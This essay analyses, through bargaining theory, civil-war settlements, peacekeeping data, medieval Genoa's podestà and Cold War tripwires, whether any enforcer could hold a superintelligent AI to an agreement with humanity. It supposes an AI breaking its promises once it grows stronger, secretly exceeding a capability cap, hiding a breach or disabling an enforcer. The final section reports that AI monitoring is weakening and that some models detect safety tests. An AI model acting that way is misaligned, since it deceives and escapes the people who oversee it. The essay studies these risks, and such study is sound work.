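# Whether any enforcer could outrank both humanity and superintelligent AI

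## Why would an agreement between people and a superintelligent AI need an enforcer?

People who sign a contract usually rely on an outside enforcer. If a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can go to court, and the court can send bailiffs. Governments that sign treaties have no such enforcer, and political scientists have studied for decades how agreements hold up without one. An agreement between humanity and a superintelligent AI, meaning one far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would resemble a treaty in this respect. Such an AI could become much stronger than its human partners and any court, army or government they might appeal to.

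Suppose that people and an AI agree to split some resources (energy, land, computing power) equally. When they sign, people could still try to shut the AI down, though they would suffer heavy losses and might fail. Some years later, the AI has improved so much that people can no longer shut it down. If it now wants more than half, and nobody has power over both parties, why would it keep to the share it agreed to?

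*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would not keep an agreement with people. According to the supplement, human honour is an evolutionary shortcut that AI training is unlikely to reproduce, and nobody could punish a superintelligent AI for breaking its word. The supplement accepts that a young AI might really bind itself, but argues that people would have no good reason to rely on this because they could not tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake.

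An enforcer, or guarantor, is a third party that makes both sides keep an agreement. It outranks the parties if it could defeat either of them even when that party resists with all it has. It deters them if it can make a breach, meaning a violation by either side, do the violator more harm than good. An enforcer may be able to deter a party without outranking it. A small country with a few nuclear missiles could never conquer a large neighbour, yet it may well deter an invasion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty, and calls it credible when others believe that the promised action will follow. Either ability could help make a promise credible, because the enforcer can impose the penalty from outside.

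### The bargaining model of war

It isn't obvious that two rivals need an enforcer. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would end in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fail to do this. In his example, two people have $100 to divide, and either can choose a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance at the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

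In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to people and AI. In his version, which also appears in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), war destroys a fraction d of the stakes and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth p(1−d) to the AI and (1−p)(1−d) to people.

With even odds and a fifth of the stakes destroyed, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. The AI prefers war to any share below 0.4, and people prefer war to any deal that gives the AI more than 0.6, because it leaves them less than 0.4. Both sides prefer any split in between to war. If the AI wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the stakes, the AI's share must lie between p(1−d) and 1−(1−p)(1−d). (Goldstein writes the upper end as (1−p)(1−d), but that is what war is worth to people, and the AI's largest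 share is one minus it.) The width of this range always equals d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

An agreement inside the range can hold without an enforcer. If the odds stay even, a half-and-half deal gives each side 0.5 and breaking it gives each 0.4, so neither has a reason to break it. Theorists call this a self-enforcing agreement. This is also why Fearon rejects the common view that wars happen simply because no world government exists to prevent them. A state is free to attack, but it has no reason to if attacking would leave it worse off than the deal on offer.

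A deal can fail because of a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to a fight but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later. Fearon illustrates one kind with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Without "an effective sheriff", neither can rely on the other's promise. The same problem arises in the worked example if striking first gives a large enough advantage. If whichever side strikes first wins 70% of the time, striking first is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Each side would need at least 0.56 to hold back, and those two shares add up to more than the whole. Fearon doubts that this problem has often been enough to cause a war by itself. He points out that European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet had lived in peace with the same weapons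 until then.

Deals can also fail because the sides disagree about who would win a war. Goldstein expects much disagreement of this kind between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought a war to learn from. An enforcer would help less with this problem, which calls for better measurement.

### When one side grows stronger

The most important commitment problem here comes from a power shift, a change in the two sides' relative strength after they make the deal. If the AI's chance of winning rises from 50% to 95%, its expected value from fighting rises to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The half-and-half deal still gives it only 0.5, so it would gain by breaking the deal.

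| AI's chance of winning | AI's fighting value | People's fighting value | AI shares that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

Peaceful deals are still possible in the last row. The AI could demand new terms, and people would do better to accept them than to fight. But the new terms would leave people with between 4% and 24% of the stakes, instead of the 50% the treaty had promised.

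People can foresee that the AI will demand a larger share once it is strong, and this can stop them from agreeing to a deal at all. Suppose the two sides are dividing a yearly income, and a war now would permanently settle who gets it. Fighting now is worth 0.4 of each year's income to people. If they hold off, the most the AI can offer in compensation is all of the first year's income. After that, the AI is strong and will not accept less than 0.76, which leaves people with 0.24 a year at best. Over five years, people can expect 2.0 years' worth of income from war and 1.96 from peace, and the gap grows every year after that. Receiving half the income every year would be better for people than either, and the AI might sincerely wish it could promise that, but it has no way to make itself keep the promise.

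Powell shows that, if the parties care enough about the future, bargaining breaks down when the shift in the odds, multiplied by (1−d), is larger than d. Here the shift gives 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is larger than the d of 0.2. With a fifth of the stakes at risk, the break-even point is a shift of 25 percentage points, shown in the middle row of the table. At 75%, the AI can still leave people the 0.4 that they could get by fighting today. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because the condition applies to the change from one round of bargaining to the next. The same rise to 95%, spread over many small steps, need not start a war, but people would still end up in the bottom row of the table.

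In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, though it may have no fear of being attacked. The problem arises even though each side in his model knows exactly what the other wants, because they lack "some third party capable of guaranteeing agreements". His main historical case is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid being attacked while it was still weak, but everyone could see that nobody would hold it to that promise once it was strong. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders readier to risk a war but was not enough to cause one.

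For people facing an AI, the counterpart of a preventive war might be the much milder step of halting its development. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI, and who do so whenever they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. Some of these halts are wasteful, because there is a later division that both sides would have preferred. If the AI could commit in advance to its later terms, the wasteful halts would disappear, so the AI has its own reason to want an enforcer, at least while people can still stop it. Mohseni also finds that people would let development continue without any commitment device if the AI cared enough about their welfare. They therefore need an enforcer when they can't vouch for the AI's goals.

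Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI power shifts to be large and fast. First, AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, and companies have a financial motive to keep supplying both. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, when earlier models lacked them entirely. Third, AI systems can help improve AI systems, so each gain may speed up the next. Sudden jumps worry him most. He cites later work by Fearon in which rational parties can bargain their way through a gradual shift. He also cites research by the political scientist Jack Levy on why rapid shifts are dangerous, which is that the declining side has less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement.

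The problem is worse because some of the things people and AI would most want to bargain over are themselves sources of power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, they give it some of the power they were afraid it would gain. Conversely, an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and people could then use the switch to extract terms the AI would never have agreed to before. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over strategic high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the territory can use it to demand more.

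The rising side could try to avoid the problem by limiting its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, raises this possibility as an objection to the standard theory and notes that states often do something similar, for instance by creating demilitarised zones. Goldstein similarly proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out self-improvement. A cap that held would remove the problem at its source, but it is another promise that could be broken, and an AI that broke it in secret would gain the strength it needed to get away with the breach. An army crossing a demilitarised zone is easy to see. Whether a cap on AI could be monitored as easily is a technical question, and the answer determines how much of the enforcer's work a cap could take over.

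### Where the model stops

Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power. He writes that strategic models of conflict would be uninteresting for systems "dramatically stronger than humans", since such models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". Under the formula, if the AI is 99% sure to win and a war would destroy only 1% of the stakes, its fighting value is about 0.98, and people can hope for a share of between 1% and 2%. A bargain is still possible in theory, but people would get so little that hardly anyone would call it a treaty.

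So the model fits the period in which people and AI might sign an agreement better than the period in which a superintelligence would have to keep it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article on proposals to trade with AI systems, also places the opportunity in the earlier period, when an AI strong enough to try to seize power, but not strong enough to be sure of succeeding, might prefer to cooperate. Some deals can begin and end within that period. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends prioritizing exchanges that both sides can verifiably complete soon, without relying on long-term promises. A lasting division of resources is different because most of its value comes after the balance of power has shifted to the AI.

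Mohseni concludes that a commitment device has the best chance if people build it while they still have leverage, either because the AI depends on what they supply or because they can seriously harm its interests. The device must also bind a party that may later be able to find ways around it. If an institution still binds the AI after people lose their leverage, he argues, whose interests the AI serves will depend on the enforcer. An enforcer strong enough to hold a superintelligence to an agreement could presumably break its own commitments.

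An enforcer would have to bind people as well as the AI. Transformer reports that researchers routinely deceive AI systems in tests, so an AI has grounds to doubt human offers. An AI that gave up its means of resistance would also be trusting people not to exploit its weakness.

The remaining questions are whether the enforcer must outrank both sides or only deter them, and who or what could do the job once AI is stronger than every human institution.

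## Must an enforcer be as strong as the party it restrains?

Once an AI is stronger than every human institution, it may seem that nobody could hold it to anything. The reasoning behind this, the strength argument, has three premises:

1. If one side would gain by breaking an agreement, the agreement will last only if a third party can make the breach cost that side more than it gains.
2. A third party can do this only if it is at least as strong as the side it restrains.
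3. Once an AI is stronger than every human institution, no third party is as strong as the AI.

If all three are true, nobody could hold such an AI to an agreement that it would gain by breaking. Premise 1 follows from the bargaining model if the AI keeps agreements only when doing so benefits it. Premise 3 depends on which enforcers are possible, and other AI systems or purpose-built hardware might qualify where human institutions do not. Premise 2 is a general claim about enforcement, so we can test it against the history of human conflicts.

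Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for a strong enforcer in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought people naturally favour themselves and seek revenge, so they keep their agreements only when they fear some power that would punish them. Hobbes held, in modernised wording, that "covenants without the sword are merely words". If no such power exists, or if it isn't strong enough to keep people safe, he thought each person may rely on his own strength.

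Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal. He wrote that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. A ruler who commands the combined strength of many such people will easily be stronger than any one of them, so under this assumption it isn't hard to find an enforcer who outranks everybody. The assumption of rough equality would not hold for a superintelligent AI.

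In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter put premise 2 in its modern form while trying to explain how civil wars end. She points out that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Walter argues that states can make peace and keep their armies, so if the other side cheats, they can fall back behind a border or a buffer zone and be no worse off than before. The two sides in a civil war have to give up territory and disband or merge their forces, and for a time neither could survive an attack. Walter thinks that even a disarmament plan with a 95% chance of going safely may look too dangerous to the people who have to disarm. This is a commitment problem in which keeping the agreement causes the dangerous shift in power.

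Walter argues that an outside guarantor can make a deal hold by ensuring that neither side gains more from cheating than from complying. For the guarantee to be credible, she says, the guarantor must have its own interest in upholding the deal, such as colonial ties or investments; be willing and able to punish whichever side breaks it; and signal its resolve, for instance by stationing troops where an attacker would run into them. On capability, she writes, "Equal or greater force is necessary for any threat to effectively deter cheating." But the guarantee she describes only has to remove the advantage of cheating, and she doesn't show that this always takes equal force.

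### What happened in the civil wars

Walter tested her theory on 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990, each with at least a thousand battle deaths a year. She counted a settlement as successful if both sides negotiated it, it left the opposition intact as a bargaining party, and it ended the war for at least five years. She graded each outside guarantee by the size of the commitment.

| Guarantee | Minimum commitment | Wars | Lasting settlements |
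|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35 | 2 |
| Weak | A public promise to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 500 soldiers | 3 | 3 |
| Strong | 10,000 soldiers | 2 | 2 |

The two sides held serious talks in 17 of the wars. All six guaranteed settlements lasted, while only two of the other eleven sets of talks succeeded. Those two, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory quite well. Neither side in either war had an organised army of its own, so nobody had to disarm in front of an enemy who might attack.

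The results support Walter's claim that guarantees matter, but they don't show that an enforcer needs equal force. By her own description, 500 soldiers are too few to stop a determined attack. In Zimbabwe, Britain sent 1,200 Commonwealth troops to stand between the Rhodesian forces and the guerrillas. In Nicaragua, the guarantee consisted of 260 unarmed United Nations (UN) peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, far too few to defeat the Nicaraguan army. The weakest guarantee was in Sudan in 1972, where the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, gave the southern rebels his personal word that they would be safe.

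A defender of premise 2 can reply that larger powers backed some of these small commitments. Walter herself says that Britain "overshadowed" Zimbabwe and Ethiopia "dwarfed" Sudan. An attack on 1,200 soldiers might have brought many more. Her cases therefore show that an enforcer doesn't need equal force on the spot, but not that it can do without equal force altogether.

Walter also noticed that the guarantees were weakest where the agreement left both sides with the most power of their own, which is more damaging to premise 2. Sudan's settlement gave the south a regional government with its own tax revenue, and split the southern command of the national army equally between northerners and southerners. Lebanon's 1958 settlement, by contrast, did little more than set up a four-man cabinet, and 14,000 American troops backed it. This suggests the force an enforcer needs depends on how well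 the parties can still defend themselves.

### Easy cases and lightly armed missions

Outside powers may offer to guarantee only settlements that would have lasted anyway. Walter tested this objection in two ways. She looked separately at the 17 wars that had talks, and guarantees still predicted success better than anything else she measured. She also looked for settlements that had everything except a working guarantee. In Uganda in December 1985, the two sides agreed to share power and create a new army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. In Chad in 1979, a promised African force did not arrive on time, and the new unity government collapsed within months.

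These cases help, but they don't remove the worry. In *Window for Peace*, Dwyer (2017) used data on civil conflicts from 1989 to 2014 and found that third parties are more likely to offer guarantees when they believe the two sides prefer a settlement to more fighting. Guarantees have also failed since Walter's period ended. As Dwyer notes, the UN agreed to monitor and verify demobilisation under comprehensive peace agreements in both Angola (1991) and Mozambique (1992). Peace lasted about twenty years in Mozambique, but Angola soon went back to war.

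Peceny and Stanley (2001) challenge Walter more directly in *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America*, arguing that outsiders can end civil wars without forceful guarantees. In their account, promoting liberal democracy in the region during the 1990s changed the warring parties' institutions and how the parties saw themselves. El Salvador's 1992 settlement was too recent for Walter's five-year test. In Guatemala, after 36 years of war, the UN's guarantee consisted of monitoring the ceasefire and verifying that the rebels disarmed. If Peceny and Stanley are right, equal force is unnecessary when the parties' goals change. That would be of limited use with an AI, because people who could reliably change what it wants would have much less need of an enforcer.

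Research on power-sharing is easier to apply here, because it concerns what each side is able to do. *Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2003) examined the 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. It used survival analysis to estimate how agreements to share or divide political, territorial, military and economic power affected how long peace lasted. *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie 2014) summarizes research of this kind as showing that countries whose agreements include more of these arrangements tend to have a lower risk of renewed war. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell 2003) found that peace was significantly more likely to last when the parties fully carried out the military part of the deal. The study covered only 16 agreements, though, and parties who fully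 carry out such a deal may be the ones who already wanted peace. According to *Power Sharing*, a later study of ethnic conflict, researchers still disagree about the value of formal power-sharing.

The best evidence on lightly armed enforcers comes from peacekeeping. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) tracks 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars to the end of 1999. In a raw comparison, peacekeepers made almost no difference, as war resumed in 42% of the cases without them and 39% of the cases with them.

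Fortna then showed that this comparison is unfair, because peacekeepers tend to go where peace is fragile, which she compared to sicker patients getting more treatment. They rarely go to countries where one side has won outright, and outright victories tend to produce the most stable peace. Among wars that had ended without a clear winner since the Cold War, peace failed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 with them. When she controlled for how the war ended, its length and death toll, the country's wealth and several other factors, she estimated that since 1989 peacekeepers had cut the risk of renewed war by almost 70% while they were in the country. The estimate rises to 84% if it also counts peace that lasted after they left.

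She also estimated the effect of each type of mission since 1989:

| Type of mission | Typical force | Cases | Change in risk of renewed war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Unarmed monitors | 7 | −81% |
| Traditional | Lightly armed soldiers, usually allowed to use force only in self-defence | 8 | −86% |
| Multidimensional | A traditional force plus many civilian staff, who may monitor elections or train police | 7 | −53% |
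| Enforcement | A larger and better armed force, with a mandate to impose peace | 12 | −43% |

If equal force were necessary, the top two rows should show little or no effect. Walter had predicted that unarmed observers without military backup would achieve very little. But the numbers are small, and only the estimate for traditional missions passes even a lenient significance test on its own, although the four together pass comfortably. The table also doesn't show that arms do harm. Enforcement missions may have had the hardest job, since they all went to wars with at least three factions and did not need the combatants' consent.

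Later research has strengthened the general finding. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the many studies published by then and concluded that researchers should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why it does. Walter's co-authorship suggests that the two lines of research have converged. There is also evidence that force helps: Paris (2014), on the blog *Political Violence at a Glance*, says that peacekeeping forces are more effective when they have more money and better arms. More force usually seems to improve an enforcer's chances, but those chances don't seem to jump when its force equals that of the parties. How unarmed peacekeepers persuade anyone is a separate question about legitimacy and information.

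### How much punishment does deterrence need?

A little arithmetic shows why equal force isn't the right test. Let g be what a side gains by a breach, q the chance that the enforcer manages to punish it, and L what the punishment costs. On average, the side that breaks the agreement gains g and loses q × L. So the breach doesn't pay if

q × L ≥ g.

In the earlier example, the AI at its strongest would gain 0.26 of the stakes by breaking the treaty (0.76 from fighting, less its treaty share of 0.5). If the enforcer has a 50% chance of punishing the breach, the punishment must reduce the AI's payoff by at least 0.52, because 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26.

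This condition does not depend on the enforcer's chance of winning a war against the AI. An enforcer certain to lose could still deter the AI if it had an even chance of first destroying something worth 0.52 to the AI. A much stronger enforcer might deter no one if nobody expected it to act. Britain and Canada were powerful enough to make a difference in Uganda in 1985, but they did not intervene. Outside forces left Laos and Vietnam after the settlements of 1973, and the fighting soon resumed in both countries. Equal strength is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. Walter's other two conditions, interest and resolve, matter because they raise q.

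The condition also has bad news for anyone hoping to rely on a weak enforcer. As the chance of punishment falls, the punishment must become more severe to make up for it:

| Chance of punishment | Smallest loss that deters a gain of 0.26 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.52 |
| 26% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.60 |
| 1% | 26.00 |

At a 10% chance of punishment, the AI would have to lose something worth 2.6 times as much as everything the two sides are dividing.

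The harm an enforcer can do must have some limit. If the largest loss it can inflict is M, deterrence fails whenever q is less than g/M. If the enforcer could only strip the AI of what it won by fighting, M would be 0.76, and the enforcer would need at least a 34% chance of success (0.26/0.76). If it could threaten a loss of 10, a 2.6% chance would be enough. Raising M lowers the chance the enforcer needs, but never to zero as long as M is finite.

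A superintelligent AI could lower q by hiding the breach, disabling the enforcer before acting, or protecting whatever the enforcer was threatening. It wouldn't have to be stronger than the enforcer in every respect to do these things, but a large lead in intelligence would make them easier.

### The podestà of Genoa

Walter's small guarantee forces often had a large state behind them. But medieval Genoa had an enforcer who kept two powerful clans at peace even though he was weaker than either. By then, the city had broken with the emperor who first sent it such an official. *On the Political Foundations of the Late Medieval Commercial Revolution* (1994), by the economic historian Avner Greif, treats the city's political institutions as self-enforcing agreements. His longer study of the city, *Building a State*, uses game theory to explain how this weak enforcer could succeed.

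Elected consuls governed Genoa in the twelfth century, but two clans, the Carmadinos and the Manecianos, held the real power. For decades each deterred the other from trying to take over. As the city grew richer, control of it became more valuable, and when the threat from the Holy Roman Empire faded, the clans fought, mainly in 1164–69 and 1189–94. In 1194 the emperor Henry VI wanted Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part and threatened to set up a rival government. The emperor's agent proposed that an outsider, called a *podestà*, govern the city. When the first *podestà* died on the campaign, the Genoese chose a replacement without asking the emperor, and they went on appointing their own.

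A podestà usually served for a year as military leader, judge and chief administrator, and brought only a modest number of soldiers. Historians have disagreed about how he kept the peace. Some saw him as a mere administrator and thought the clans behaved because cooperation was profitable. Greif objects that cooperation had been just as profitable under the consuls, yet it failed to prevent civil war. Others thought the podestà had enough soldiers to impose peace on the clans. Greif doubts this too, because a podestà that strong could have made himself dictator, and none did.

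Greif argues that the podestà was strong enough to decide a fight between the clans but too weak to win one alone. In his model, one clan first decides whether to attack, and the other decides whether to fight back. The podestà can then oppose the attacker, stand aside, or join the attacker in return for a reward. Peace holds if everyone expects him to oppose the attacker when, and only when, the victim also fights. This gives the victim a reason to fight, because the podestà won't help otherwise, and the podestà has a reason to help because he won't be fighting alone. The first clan foresees this and doesn't attack.

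For these expectations to be reasonable, three conditions must hold:

- The podestà must do better by opposing an attack than by joining it. His wage, multiplied by the chance of saving the city's government and reduced by the cost of fighting, must be at least as large as any reward he could expect from the attacker.
- The victim must do better by fighting beside him than by giving in, so together they need a reasonable chance of winning.
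- The attacker must expect to lose more than it gains by facing both of them.

The condition about the podestà's wage explains why his weakness was useful. A clan could promise him a fortune for his help, but once it controlled the city it would pay him only as much as he could get by fighting it. Suppose controlling Genoa is worth 60 to him, he has one chance in six of beating the clan, and he loses 12 by fighting. Fighting for his reward would bring him 60/6 − 12 = −2, so the clan could pay him nothing. If his wage is 30, and he and the victim together have an even chance of defeating the attack, opposing it brings him 30/2 − 12 = 3, which is more than he would get by helping the clan. With a larger army he could have demanded a larger reward, and the clan's promise would have been more tempting.

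The Genoese added many rules to keep the podestà honest. A council with members from each part of the city chose him, so that no clan could control the choice. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, buy property, do business or socialise in Genoa. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then leave the city for several years. The office lasted for about 150 years, despite some temporary crises. Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year from 1191 to 1214, twice the rate of the previous thirty years.

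### When one side is far ahead

Suppose that the clans have strengths of 50 and 45, that the podestà has a strength of 10, and that the stronger side always wins. If the first clan attacks, it faces 45 + 10 = 55 and loses. If the second clan attacks, it faces 60 and loses. The podestà would lose to either clan alone, yet he can stop both. (In Greif's model the stronger side is only more likely to win, so the podestà makes an attack a worse bet without making it hopeless.)

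He needs so little strength because the gap between the clans is only 5. An enforcer who will fight beside the victim only has to be stronger than the difference between the attacker and the victim, not as strong as the attacker. Premise 2 doesn't account for the victim's strength because it compares the enforcer only with the attacker.

If the first clan grew to 200 while the others stayed the same, the second clan and the podestà would still have only 55 between them and would lose badly. To tip the balance, the podestà would need a strength of more than 155, and he would have to match any further growth in the clan's strength unit for unit. If the clan grew to 2,000, he would need more than 1,955, nearly as much as the clan itself. An enforcer that relies on tipping the balance must therefore be about as strong as the attacker when the victim's strength is negligible by comparison. A podestà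 with a strength of 156 would also be more than three times as strong as the second clan, which would then have to worry about who restrained him.

Genoa's system failed less dramatically. According to Greif, it worked only while the clans were roughly equal, and it gave them a strong incentive to keep arming. The podestà couldn't crush a rebellious clan without putting the other in control, and his wage depended on no clan dominating the city when his term ended. The punishment a rebel could expect, L in the deterrence condition, was therefore limited, while the city's growing wealth kept raising g, the gain from rebellion. After 1339 the podestà could no longer keep the peace, and Genoa went through 39 revolts and civil wars in the next two hundred years.

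The modern evidence also comes mostly from conflicts in which no side was far stronger than the others. Among Walter's 17 wars with talks, the only factor besides a guarantee that significantly predicted success was a military stalemate. Fortna found that peacekeepers are much less likely to go to countries with large armies. None went to the civil wars within China or Russia, and states such as India and Nigeria kept them out of their own conflicts even while sending troops to peacekeeping missions elsewhere. The only country with a larger-than-average army in her data that received peacekeepers was Iraq, and that was an enforcement mission. So the good record of lightly armed missions comes from parties weak enough, or willing enough, to let them in, and there is little evidence that such missions can restrain a party strong enough to refuse them.

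Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule. A weaker enforcer can restrain a stronger party if it can do enough damage with a high enough probability, or if it can combine its strength with the victim's. Both become harder as the stronger party's lead grows, because the chance of punishment falls and the victim has less to contribute. An enforcer like the podestà might hold people and an AI to an agreement while people could still put up a serious fight. If the AI had an overwhelming lead, a weaker enforcer would need a way to punish a breach with almost no help from people.

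## Does a tripwire work with no stronger force behind it?

A weak enforcer doesn't have to punish anyone itself if an attack on it would bring in somebody stronger. A tripwire is a small force or an automatic trigger that sets off a larger response when violated. Some of the small guarantee forces in the civil wars Walter studied may have been tripwires, since a large state backed them.

The classic case is West Berlin during the Cold War, deep inside communist East Germany. The Western allies kept about 12,000 troops there, 7,000 of them American. The Soviet army could easily have overrun them. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what so few soldiers could do, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." A promise to defend Berlin might have been a bluff, but Schelling thought that if thousands of American soldiers died there, their government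 could not gracefully stay out of the fighting.

A tripwire of this kind consists of a way to detect the violation, a commitment to respond, and a reserve strong enough to make the response matter. *Credible Commitments* separates the first two with the example of American troops in Europe. The troops served as "plate glass" because the Soviets could not get past them without an unmistakable attack, and as a trip-wire because America would then have to fight.

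Schelling warned that a commitment with loopholes is weak, because an adversary will expect the committed party to use them. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers could read their obligation as covering only their part of the city, and they left the wall standing. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected this.

Detection, response and reserve all have to work, so their chances multiply. The result is q, the chance that the enforcer punishes a breach in the previous section's deterrence condition. If each part has an 80% chance of working, q is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the reserve has only a 10% chance, q cannot exceed 10%, however good the other two parts are.

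### Do small forces deter?

Reiter and Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small deployments deter much less than Schelling thought, partly because dead soldiers don't force a government to fight. In the autumn of 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. After losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. In the early 1990s, UN peacekeepers in Rwanda died waiting for reinforcements that never came.

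Their other reason is that an attacker may hope to win before the reserve arrives. In March 1949, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. Stalin refused, partly because of the Americans. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 American troops remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be "quick and speedy" so that the Americans would have no time to react.

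The United States then fought a major war in Korea. It had the reserve and the will to use it, but the tripwire still failed to deter because Stalin had expected any help to come too late. Reiter and Poast find similar reasoning among German generals before 1914. The generals assumed that Britain would fight if they invaded Belgium, but they planned the invasion anyway because they expected British troops to arrive after the important battles. Reiter and Poast argue that a large British force already in Belgium might have deterred them, while a token force would only have confirmed their belief that Britain would fight.

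The Belgian argument is a guess about something that never happened. The Korean comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the troop cuts, because much else changed between Kim's two requests, including the communist victory in China's civil war. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the cuts were enough to cause the invasion.

Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, is more optimistic. He argues that a small combat force can deter a conventional war if its soldiers' deaths would inflame nationalism at home, which he expects in any modern state, and if the defender can send a second wave of troops. He says deterrence failed in Cyprus, where the defender could not send one. He might reply that Korea in 1950 was a poor test, since North Korea described the remaining Americans as instructors. Both sides of this debate think the reserve is essential, but they disagree about whether it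 can arrive after the fighting starts or must already be there in enough strength to slow the attack.

Even Berlin may not show that tripwires work. Reiter and Poast report that Soviet and East German records contain no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency, so the garrison may have had nothing to deter. A defender of Schelling could reply that successful deterrence would also leave few plans in the archives. The records fit both explanations, so Berlin is weak evidence for either.

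Surveys test the commitment part more directly. In a survey by the political scientist Michael Tomz, which Reiter and Poast describe, Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who backed down after threatening an invader if 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Musgrave and Ward (2023), in *The tripwire effect*, looked for such effects with a vignette experiment, which varies a detail of an imaginary crisis to see whether people's answers change, and a conjoint experiment, which varies many details at random to estimate how much each one matters. According to Reiter and Poast, Musgrave and Ward found effects that were small, limited to certain situations, or absent.

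Ward and Musgrave's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* describes preliminary results from a survey about Korea, in which Americans' support for intervening depended most on how they expected the fighting to go and what it would cost. Ward and Musgrave allow that soldiers' deaths might still make it easier to get approval from Congress. If the results are right, the commitment to respond depends partly on the force behind the tripwire, because people are less willing to respond when they expect to lose. A tripwire against a much stronger AI could then fail both because people might be unable to win and because they might be unwilling to try.

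A small force also has to convince the allies it protects. *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a response to Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg's article on "trivial tripwires", credits them with showing that some military activities reassure allies more than others, depending on both resolve and capability. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg recommend replacing vulnerable American ground troops with unmanned weapons and offshore forces, whereas Schelling thought such troops were useful because they could die.

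### Detecting a breach by an AI

AI developers already use something like a tripwire, called an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a specified action if a warning sign appears. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might have to add safeguards before releasing it. A stricter commitment might require the developer to stop training.

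As of 2026, companies are still changing the thresholds that trigger their commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. A company may have good reason to revise a threshold as tests improve, but if it can rewrite its own trigger, it has the kind of loophole Schelling warned about. These commitments also bind only the developer. A treaty with an AI would need triggers that both sides had accepted, such as the AI using more computing power than the treaty allows.

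Detection is already becoming harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers commonly use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them.

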